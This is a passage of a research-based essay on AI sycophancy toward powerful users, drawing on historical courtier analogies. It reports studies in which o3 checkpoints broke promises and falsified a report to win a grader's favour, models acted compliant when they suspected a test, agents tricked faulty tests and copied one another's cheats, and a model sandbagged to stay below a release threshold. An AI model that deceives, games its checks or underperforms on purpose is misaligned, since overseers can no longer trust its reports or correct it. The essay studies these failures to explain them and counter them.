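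The comparisons give this theory only modest support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) scored the answers in three large collections for how far they agreed with the user. Excluding the many pairs in which both answers agreed equally, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. They often did so when the user was right, which is no fault. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, voters on a public website that ranks chatbots still tended to prefer agreement, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

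A slight preference for agreeable answers can still have a large effect, because a model trained to win comparisons won't necessarily agree only as often as agreement wins in the data. If the agreeable answer wins 59 times in 100 and the model can learn nothing else about when it wins, the model will win most often by always agreeing. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy, length and other qualities, so training rewards other things that can outweigh agreement.

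Developers also use AI judges, which score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained copies of a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This shows that criteria emphasising kindness can reward flattery, but the values were selected for that effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

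*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and preference training usually follows. Few developers release the intermediate versions, so the study used three small open models whose developers do. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it shared the user's opinion on politics or philosophy, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

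| Test | Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
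| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92 per cent of what it would be after preference training. On personal advice, the large increase came during supervised fine-tuning.

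The 92 per cent figure makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 on the opinion test, so sycophancy should be measured from there. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above 50 after supervised fine-tuning and 43.5 points above it in its final version, so after fine-tuning it had reached only about two-thirds of its final level. Most of the remaining increase came from a further round of reinforcement learning after preference training. Later stages can therefore matter, even if preference training often does little.

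Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training texts. In each model, they found a pattern of activity that goes with agreeing with the user. Strengthening this pattern made the models more sycophantic, although one responded only weakly. They then measured how strongly different texts activated the pattern. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning. The four highest-scoring collections for each model also came from supervised fine-tuning. High-scoring texts tended to describe named people and to use words such as "pleased" and "glad".

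This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that those texts caused the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also admit that they cannot resolve one complication. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so a small model that imitates them may learn a tendency to agree that came from human approval in the larger models' training. The GPT-4o update does not contradict these results, because a model can be agreeable before anyone rates its answers, and a badly chosen score can then make it more so.

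Developers can also assign a model a personality. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more. But most models agreed less when playing a character than when playing none, so an assigned personality is at most a minor cause.

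### Who is the AI's patron?

A courtier knew whose favour he needed. An AI model answers users, but its behaviour comes from training, in which a grader scores its answers on the developer's behalf. As long as the grader rewards what both users and developers want, the model's behaviour doesn't show whether it has learned to follow the user, the developer or the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI leaders who wanted double ones. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The team then gave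 both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the marks that its documents said the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader rather than OpenAI's leaders. The choice of marks has no right answer, so neither good sense nor ethics could explain a difference between the copies.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law, which served as a control. When the documents set users against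 leadership, the result changed comparatively little between versions. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted.

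| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finished tasks | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did after learning that the grader wanted finished tasks. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, then made the promise and broke it. The gap between early and late versions also appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

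OpenAI never released these versions, and o3 is now an old model. The experiments also concerned code and promises, so they do not show that a chatbot praises a business plan to earn a score. But the concern has outlasted o3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade or reward them.

The results suggest that the patron of a heavily trained model may be whoever or whatever sets its score. Users become patrons when their ratings feed into that score, as they did for the GPT-4o update. Developers choose the grader but may not get what they want from it. Just as Liu Jin gave orders in the emperor's name that the emperor might not have given, a grader can reward behavior that the developer who chose it has forbidden.

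### Does a powerful user get a different answer?

The experiments on rank are few and they conflict. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, along with a user's opinion about the answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In some versions the user claimed to be an expert, said he would evaluate the response, or warned the model not to let him down. These differences mattered very little. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 percentage points between a user who claimed to be an expert and one who said he was an amateur, or between a user who said he would judge the model and one who said he always trusted AI.

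Other wordings mattered much more. If the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought, a wrong opinion cut accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. A wrong opinion attributed to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 points. Confident users also had more influence than hesitant ones.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models deferred more often when the user appeared to be an expert, whether or not the models had been certain of their first answer. Seo and colleagues asked short questions with undisputed answers and stated the user's opinion at the start, whereas Guo and colleagues used harder questions and challenged the model after it had answered. Models may give more weight to an expert's opinion when the question is difficult, and in that case some deference is sensible.

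Information about a user can make a model more likely to agree with him inappropriately, even if he never mentions his rank. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people with ordinary lives and opinions, but a minister's assistant would presumably have a profile of the minister.

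None of these experiments closely resembles Xiang Kai's situation. None compared what a model tells a junior clerk with what it tells a head of government whose policy is failing or a chief executive whose product is dangerous. A user who says he is an expert is also claiming knowledge, whereas Emperor Huan's power did not depend on how much he knew about the stars. There is too little evidence to conclude whether AI systems flatter powerful people more than others.

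### Agreement that pays without a motive

The reporting inequality also applies to a model in training if its quantities are measured in points. M is the number of points a grader deducts because an answer is unwelcome, C is the number it deducts when it detects that an agreeable answer is wrong, and q is the chance that it detects the error. When M < q × C, candid answers score higher on average, and training makes them more common. Otherwise, training makes agreement more common.

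Suppose the grader takes off 2 points for an unwelcome answer and 10 for an error it notices. If it notices one error in ten, an agreeable but wrong answer loses 1 point on average and a correct but unwelcome one loses 2, so training favours agreement. If it notices three in ten, the agreeable answer loses 3 points on average, so training favours candour.

The first case is likely when users do the rating. A user who holds a false belief is unlikely to notice that an answer confirming it is wrong, so q is lowest where correction is most needed. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who called a flattering chatbot objective, would not have penalized it. A larger penalty helps little when q is close to zero. Even an expert grader may struggle with personal advice, because there is often no agreed answer to check against.

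Kalbu knew what an angry king could do to him and chose his words accordingly. A model can learn to tell users what they want to hear without expecting a penalty or wanting approval, because training strengthens whatever scored well over a great many examples. The habit can persist after training, in conversations that nobody is scoring. Kudurru wrote to Esarhaddon once he was away from the conspirators, but a model that has learned to agree does not become candid just because its user is harmless. The late versions of o3 were more like courtiers, because their behavior depended heavily on what they had learned about the grader.

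The inequality also leaves out two of the causes researchers have proposed. A model can make an error of judgement by giving a user's opinion too much weight as evidence, even if no reward is involved when it answers. It can also learn to agree by imitating agreeable example answers during supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, an apprentice astrologer who had copied a hundred of Kalbu's reports might have called the next eclipse "obscure" without ever having met the king.

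## Which ways of catching a dishonest advisor work for AI?

An apprentice who wrote "obscure" out of habit would have misled the king as badly as one who wrote it out of fear, but an astrologer trained in another city could have caught either. A second AI model can catch this kind of habitual error in the same way, provided it hasn't learned the same habit. Rulers also compared reports, relied on informers, tested predictions against the sky and sent outsiders to look. People who depend on AI advice can copy all of these checks.

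### Three models in separate rooms

An Assyrian king who wanted independent readings had to keep his diviners physically apart. A leader's office can separate AI models just by asking them in different sessions, but this helps less the more often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three advisors each miss a danger 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they always miss the same dangers, all three miss it 20 per cent of the time, so asking three catches no more dangers than asking one.

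| How the errors of the three overlap | All three miss the danger |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Identical on 39% of questions, independent on the rest | 8.3% |
| Always identical | 20% |

The 39 per cent comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the paper counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

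Some of those sentences were ambiguous, so a few "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the models also had about two effective votes when they had to pick the better of two answers, and Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the overlap.

The average correlation between pairs also leaves the risk of a joint failure uncertain. If three advisors each miss 20 per cent of dangers and every pair has a correlation of 0.39, the chance that all three miss the same danger can be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this uncertainty holds generally, and measures joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, although the correlations between pairs implied only 2.3 per cent. That is only 17 problems, but the weaker models cannot have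 inflated the figure, because a problem counted only if every model failed it. Chen also tested the models on graduate-level science questions with the multiple-choice options removed, which is closer to how a leader asks for advice, since leaders rarely supply a list of options that includes the right one. The models all failed together on 12.7 per cent of those questions.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how 15 open models judged the same factual claims, in one set of tests by reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation of errors was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent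 for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

The arithmetic explains why. If two advisors each miss a share p of dangers and their errors have correlation ρ, they both miss

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

of them. With p at 20 per cent, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving p to 10 per cent, with ρ still at 0.36, cuts them to 4.2 per cent. So an office should usually prefer two accurate models to two merely different ones. Part of that gain may disappear, because better models also tend to make more similar mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found.

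The office also needs a rule for how many warnings should prompt it to act. Suppose each of the three models misses 20 per cent of dangers. If the office acts only when at least two models warn, it will miss 10.4 per cent of dangers, even if the models err independently. If one warning is enough, it will miss 0.8 per cent. But if each model also raises a false alarm about one safe plan in ten, the office will have to look into 27 per cent of its safe plans. That is manageable if looking into a plan takes an afternoon and doesn't require anything as drastic as enthroning a substitute king.

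Asking several models the same question separately is worth doing, mainly because it costs little money. It can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but it will often miss one that most models share, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Hiding what the leader thinks

If a panel's members all know what the leader believes, they have the same reason to go wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models agreed with a user's simple statement of a wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time, averaged over seven model families. The leader can't fix this by telling the models to ignore his view. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), such an instruction left most of the sycophancy in place and made some models worse. The office has to take the leader's opinion out of the question. It should also watch the question's wording, since Dubois,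 Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that a user's phrasing changes how sycophantic the answer is.

It should also leave out his rank. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, gave six open models harmful texts that they had correctly judged unsafe, then added a message in which a supposed senior authority called each text safe. One model reversed 99 per cent of its correct verdicts, another reversed 76 per cent, two reversed about a third, and two reversed none. These are small models, several from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The differences between models matter more, because an office that had tested only one of the two models that reversed none would have concluded that rank makes no difference.

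Some questions reveal the leader's opinion however carefully his staff word them. If a minister's office asks whether the minister's own reform is working, a model can infer which answer would be welcome, just as Sennacherib's diviners could have guessed what he wanted to hear as a grieving son. In such cases, the office can ask opposite versions of the question in separate sessions. For example, it can ask in one session whether a dam will be finished by June, and in another whether the dam will still be unfinished in June. If the model answers yes to both, the staff can see the contradiction without knowing anything about dams.

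Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to count errors that two models share. Suppose two models read 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, the contradictions expose 6 shared errors. In the other 4, they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

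One check is to ask a model whether the dam will be finished by June, and then ask separately whether it will be late. A model that simply agrees with whatever it reads will say yes to both, so this is a better check than the Assyrian practice of reading a second sheep's entrails. But it won't catch a model that has worked out that the minister wants the dam finished by June, because that model can say yes to the first question and no to the second.

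### When models confer

The Song observatories stopped being useful to the court once their staffs began agreeing on reports in advance. AI models can lose much of their independence just by reading one another's answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had 23 open models answer questions, then told each one that several other models all disagreed with it. The models abandoned 22.8 per cent of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and 71 per cent when they had to recall a fact without options.

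Developers often let models debate in the hope that they will correct one another. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a small model with the same copies reconsidering their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate made the group's decision about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote in two of the three models tested. But it also increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3 to 7 points compared with reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds, the three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 for the copies that had worked alone.

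Many of the debaters changed their minds before giving any reasons. Batra and colleagues interrupted them right after they read the others' answers and made them choose. In about half to two-thirds of the cases where a debater would go on to change its answer, it already chose the new one at this point. A leader reading the transcript would see three advisors who seem to reason their way to agreement, although much of the reasoning came after the decision.

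Kalbu's partners knew what the signs meant when they called them obscure, and a model can similarly hold information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority. In three of the four models tested, that activity still contained the intermediate fact behind the agent's original answer. A unanimous vote may therefore overstate how much the models agree.

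Conferring can also help. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied five copies of GPT-4o and found that when at least one had the right answer, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones. An office can keep this benefit by recording every model's first answer before any model reads the others' answers, then treating any later change as a claim to investigate. An office that sees only the final consensus, like the Song officials who compared two matching reports each morning, can't tell whether the agreement was independent.

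A shared document can do the same damage as a debate. When Hu and Qu showed their six models a message in which six invented colleagues wrongly called a harmless text unsafe, a majority of the panel flagged every harmless text, compared with 43 per cent when the invented colleagues abstained. The models were much less likely to follow a false "safe" from such colleagues, so the panel missed few additional dangers. False alarms are less harmful than missed dangers for a leader who wants warnings, but a panel that flags everything gives him no information.

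### Teams in which nobody checks

Many AI advisors now work in teams, with one agent dividing up a job among others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether such a team is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test, and no one else, would cost $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many patients to put at risk to save money.

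A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, built programs that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 1 to 5 points for two less capable ones. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An office therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or a team's results on another task, to predict how that team will behave.

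Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It can happen without any dishonesty, because each agent does its own part and treats the whole as somebody else's concern. The link was weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one model.

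Most of the obvious remedies failed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a document setting out what safety required. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent.

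Five senior Assyrian scholars put their names to the letter about enthroning a substitute king, which spread the blame for bad news. In the AI teams, sharing responsibility meant that nobody looked for the bad news. The remedy is easy enough to adopt now, although the evidence comes only from Anthropic's models and from a conflict between safety and cost, and no agent in the sepsis task had to tell a powerful person that he was wrong.

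### Cheating that spreads, and agents that warn

Shen Kuo wrote that everyone at court knew the astronomers were copying their positions from a table and did not mind. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how AI agents respond when they see a colleague get away with cheating. The agents had to write programs, each of which was checked by automatic tests, one of them faulty. An agent that stayed honest could hand in working code and fail that test, or point out that the test was wrong. The only way to pass was to write code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade.

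When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, they cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The reviewer in the middle case approved only one cheat in 172, but it didn't stop the cheating, because the rejected code stayed in the record and other agents could reuse the method. Dismissing the six Song officials had much the same weakness, since their successors knew how the copying worked.

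Warnings from other agents worked better than the reviewer. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Esarhaddon's covenant also relied on the idea that one honest member can stop a group's bad habit. But the warning has to come early. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

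The choice of model mattered more than the warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the experiments were about programming, where a copied cheat passes immediately. Nobody has shown that a flattering memo spreads through a team of AI advisors in the same way. An office that stores past advice for its agents to consult should still assume that it might, and remove advice it has found to be false, because marking it as rejected isn't enough.

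### Questions with known answers

Ferdinand Verbiest won his place at the Qing court by predicting shadows that anyone could measure. An office can check an AI advisor against the facts in the same way, by asking it questions the office already knows the answers to or by having it make forecasts and scoring them later.

A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advisor believes that a project has a 70 per cent chance of failing. If it says so, its average score will be 0.21. If it flatters the leader by putting the chance at 10 per cent, the average will be 0.57. The advisor therefore does best by reporting what it believes, unlike the worker in Prendergast's model, whom the manager judged by her own opinion.

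An advisor can flatter the leader and still get a good overall score. If 5 in every 100 scored forecasts concern the leader's own projects, and the advisor is honest about the other 95, flattery in those 5 worsens its average only from 0.21 to 0.23. The office would need to score forecasts about the leader's projects separately, but few offices will have many of them.

Like Verbiest's shadow predictions, a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is also a poor guide to how it will answer under pressure, such as when a minister asks about his reform. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises, with and without misleading suggestions from a user. When the suggestion came with a wrong argument written by another model, performance fell by 34 per cent on average. Models that did well without suggestions were only slightly better at resisting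 them, and some of the best performers were among the most easily misled.

Scored forecasts are the best available check on an advisor's knowledge, but much of the advice leaders need is never scored. Nobody can look up whether a war was just or whether an apology was owed. Even a factual warning may go unscored if the leader acts on it. When an advisor predicts that a product will injure customers and the company withdraws it, no one learns whether the prediction was right, just as no one could tell whether a *namburbi* had worked or the omen had been false.

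### When the model suspects a test

A test is also less useful if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models did this, and in which some acted compliant during a test while pursuing other aims elsewhere.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 30 per cent of real conversations but in only 2 per cent of conversations it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of test questions as tests, the testers will measure a flattery rate of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30, or 7.6 per cent, which is about a quarter of the real rate. Asking more questions of the same kind will make them more confident in this wrong figure.

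How much this matters depends on why the model flatters. If it learned to agree by imitating agreeable examples, it will probably also agree during the test, and the testers will catch it. Shapira and colleagues' models seem to have been like this, since they answered much the same whether or not they thought the user would see the reply. The late version of o3, by contrast, kept or broke its promises depending on what it had learned about the grader. A model like that could pass a test of candour and still flatter its users.

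The Han emperor dealt with this problem sensibly when he secretly told another official to keep watching for the eclipse of 193. An office can similarly hide its tests among real work by reusing old questions from its own files, with the names and dates changed, once it knows how events turned out. The files should be private, because a model may have read about public events in training. Tests hidden this way are harder to recognise, but the office cannot be sure the model never recognises one.

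### Evaluators inside a company

Outsiders can also examine a developer's models up close. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

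Anthropic had the right, however, to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that something is missing, whereas Sennacherib did not know this when he read that a sign was obscure. But they cannot judge the missing evidence.

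The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

These evaluators resemble the observers Esarhaddon kept in distant cities because they make it harder for a company to hide a problem with its models. But they do not read the advice a particular president or chief executive receives, which also depends on things the developer may never see, such as his staff's instructions to the model and the information it has stored about him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a short profile of the user can make a model agree when it should not. To check whether this is happening to a particular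 leader, someone in his own office would have to put his questions to a fresh copy of the model without the profile, compare the answers, and show him the difference. That person would have the same reasons to keep quiet as his other advisors.

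## How can an AI system be made candid with a powerful user?

A leader would need less of this checking if his AI advisor were candid to begin with. Developers can score answers in training so that the model is penalized less for reporting bad news (a lower M in the reporting inequality) or more, on average, for hiding it (a higher q × C). But a leader can reword his question until he likes the answer, change the model's instructions, have his staff retrain it, or buy a different model.

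### Training a model to disregard the user's opinion

A leader's office can leave the leader's opinion out of a question, and consistency training teaches a model to answer as if the user's opinion had been left out. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Then they added a line in which the user preferred a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to reply as it had the first time.

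The model's own answers serve as the training examples, so the developer doesn't have to use examples from an older model or write new ones whenever its rules change. When the team used examples from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results were worse in nearly every comparison.

A second version of the method works on the model's internal activity. In one small model, the team recorded this activity while the model read the plain question, then copied it into a run where the question came with the user's opinion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 per cent. The team then trained models to produce the plain-question activity on their own. Both versions of the method reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, and neither lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

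Consistency training cannot correct a mistake the model would have made anyway. It also helps little when the question reveals what the leader hopes to hear, because then there is no separate opinion for the model to ignore.

Another difficulty is that the leader may be right. Suppose a minister and a model disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. If the minister is right on 30, a model that always gives in is right 30 times and a model that never gives in is right 70 times. On subjects the minister knows well, he might be right on 60, and the model that never gives in would be right only 40 times. A model that could identify who had the better evidence 80 per cent of the time would be right 80 times in both cases.

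Attempts to reduce sycophancy can produce a stubborn model. Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to users, and in open models they also adjusted the internal activity linked to sycophancy. The models accepted fewer of the user's suggestions, but they also accepted fewer from reliable sources, which the instructions had not mentioned. The correlation between the two declines was 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in the open ones. Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests used wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether the trained models would still accept a good correction. A developer that measures only sycophancy could easily mistake a stubborn model for a candid one.

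### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach is to reward the model for reporting honestly on its answer, without trying to change the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities. A further message then asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. A second grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the first, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the points it gained by cheating.

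OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to admit was higher. If it had broken instructions in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 11 per cent of those violations.

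In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

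In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader. The model gets more reward by cheating. A separate grader then judges its confession, and a false confession might trick that grader half the time too. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the confession grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward than a false one. They compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in.

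Sennacherib's threat had made silence more dangerous for his scholars, but it risked causing false alarms. Confession training makes it safe to tell the truth and marks down false confessions, so a model gains nothing by admitting to everything. However, it gives the model no reason to stop flattering. Suppose the main grader gives flattery 5 points and a candid answer 3. An honest confession earns another 3 points, and a false one earns 1.5 on average.

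| What the model does | Points if the developer ignores the confession | Points if the developer deducts 4 for admitted flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters and admits it | 8 | 4 |
| Flatters and denies it | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Answers candidly and reports this honestly | 6 | 6 |

In the first case the model flatters and admits it. If the developer punished the model for what it admitted, then with these numbers it would keep flattering and start denying it. The developer would do better to use the confessions to find where the main grader rewards flattery, and then correct the grader. OpenAI itself says confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

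Confessions may also miss sycophancy. Most of the failures in OpenAI's tests came from genuine confusion, and a model that doesn't recognise its answer as flattery can't confess to it. Barak and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, a model that watches another model, could tell when a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's written reasoning. The user's opinion is one such influence, although Barak and colleagues note that these tests did not suit confessions well.

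Some confessions were also incomplete in a way that Kalbu would have recognised. In one test, developers had said they would not release a model that scored above 50 per cent. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but often did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may give bad news kindly, but it may not mislead. If a plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the principal's decision.

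In the February 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI said it wanted models to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. About two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The rule against flattery remains. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it should also be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what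 it is unsure of.

The best evidence on whether models follow these rules comes from OpenAI itself. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models with 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Spec, and another model graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

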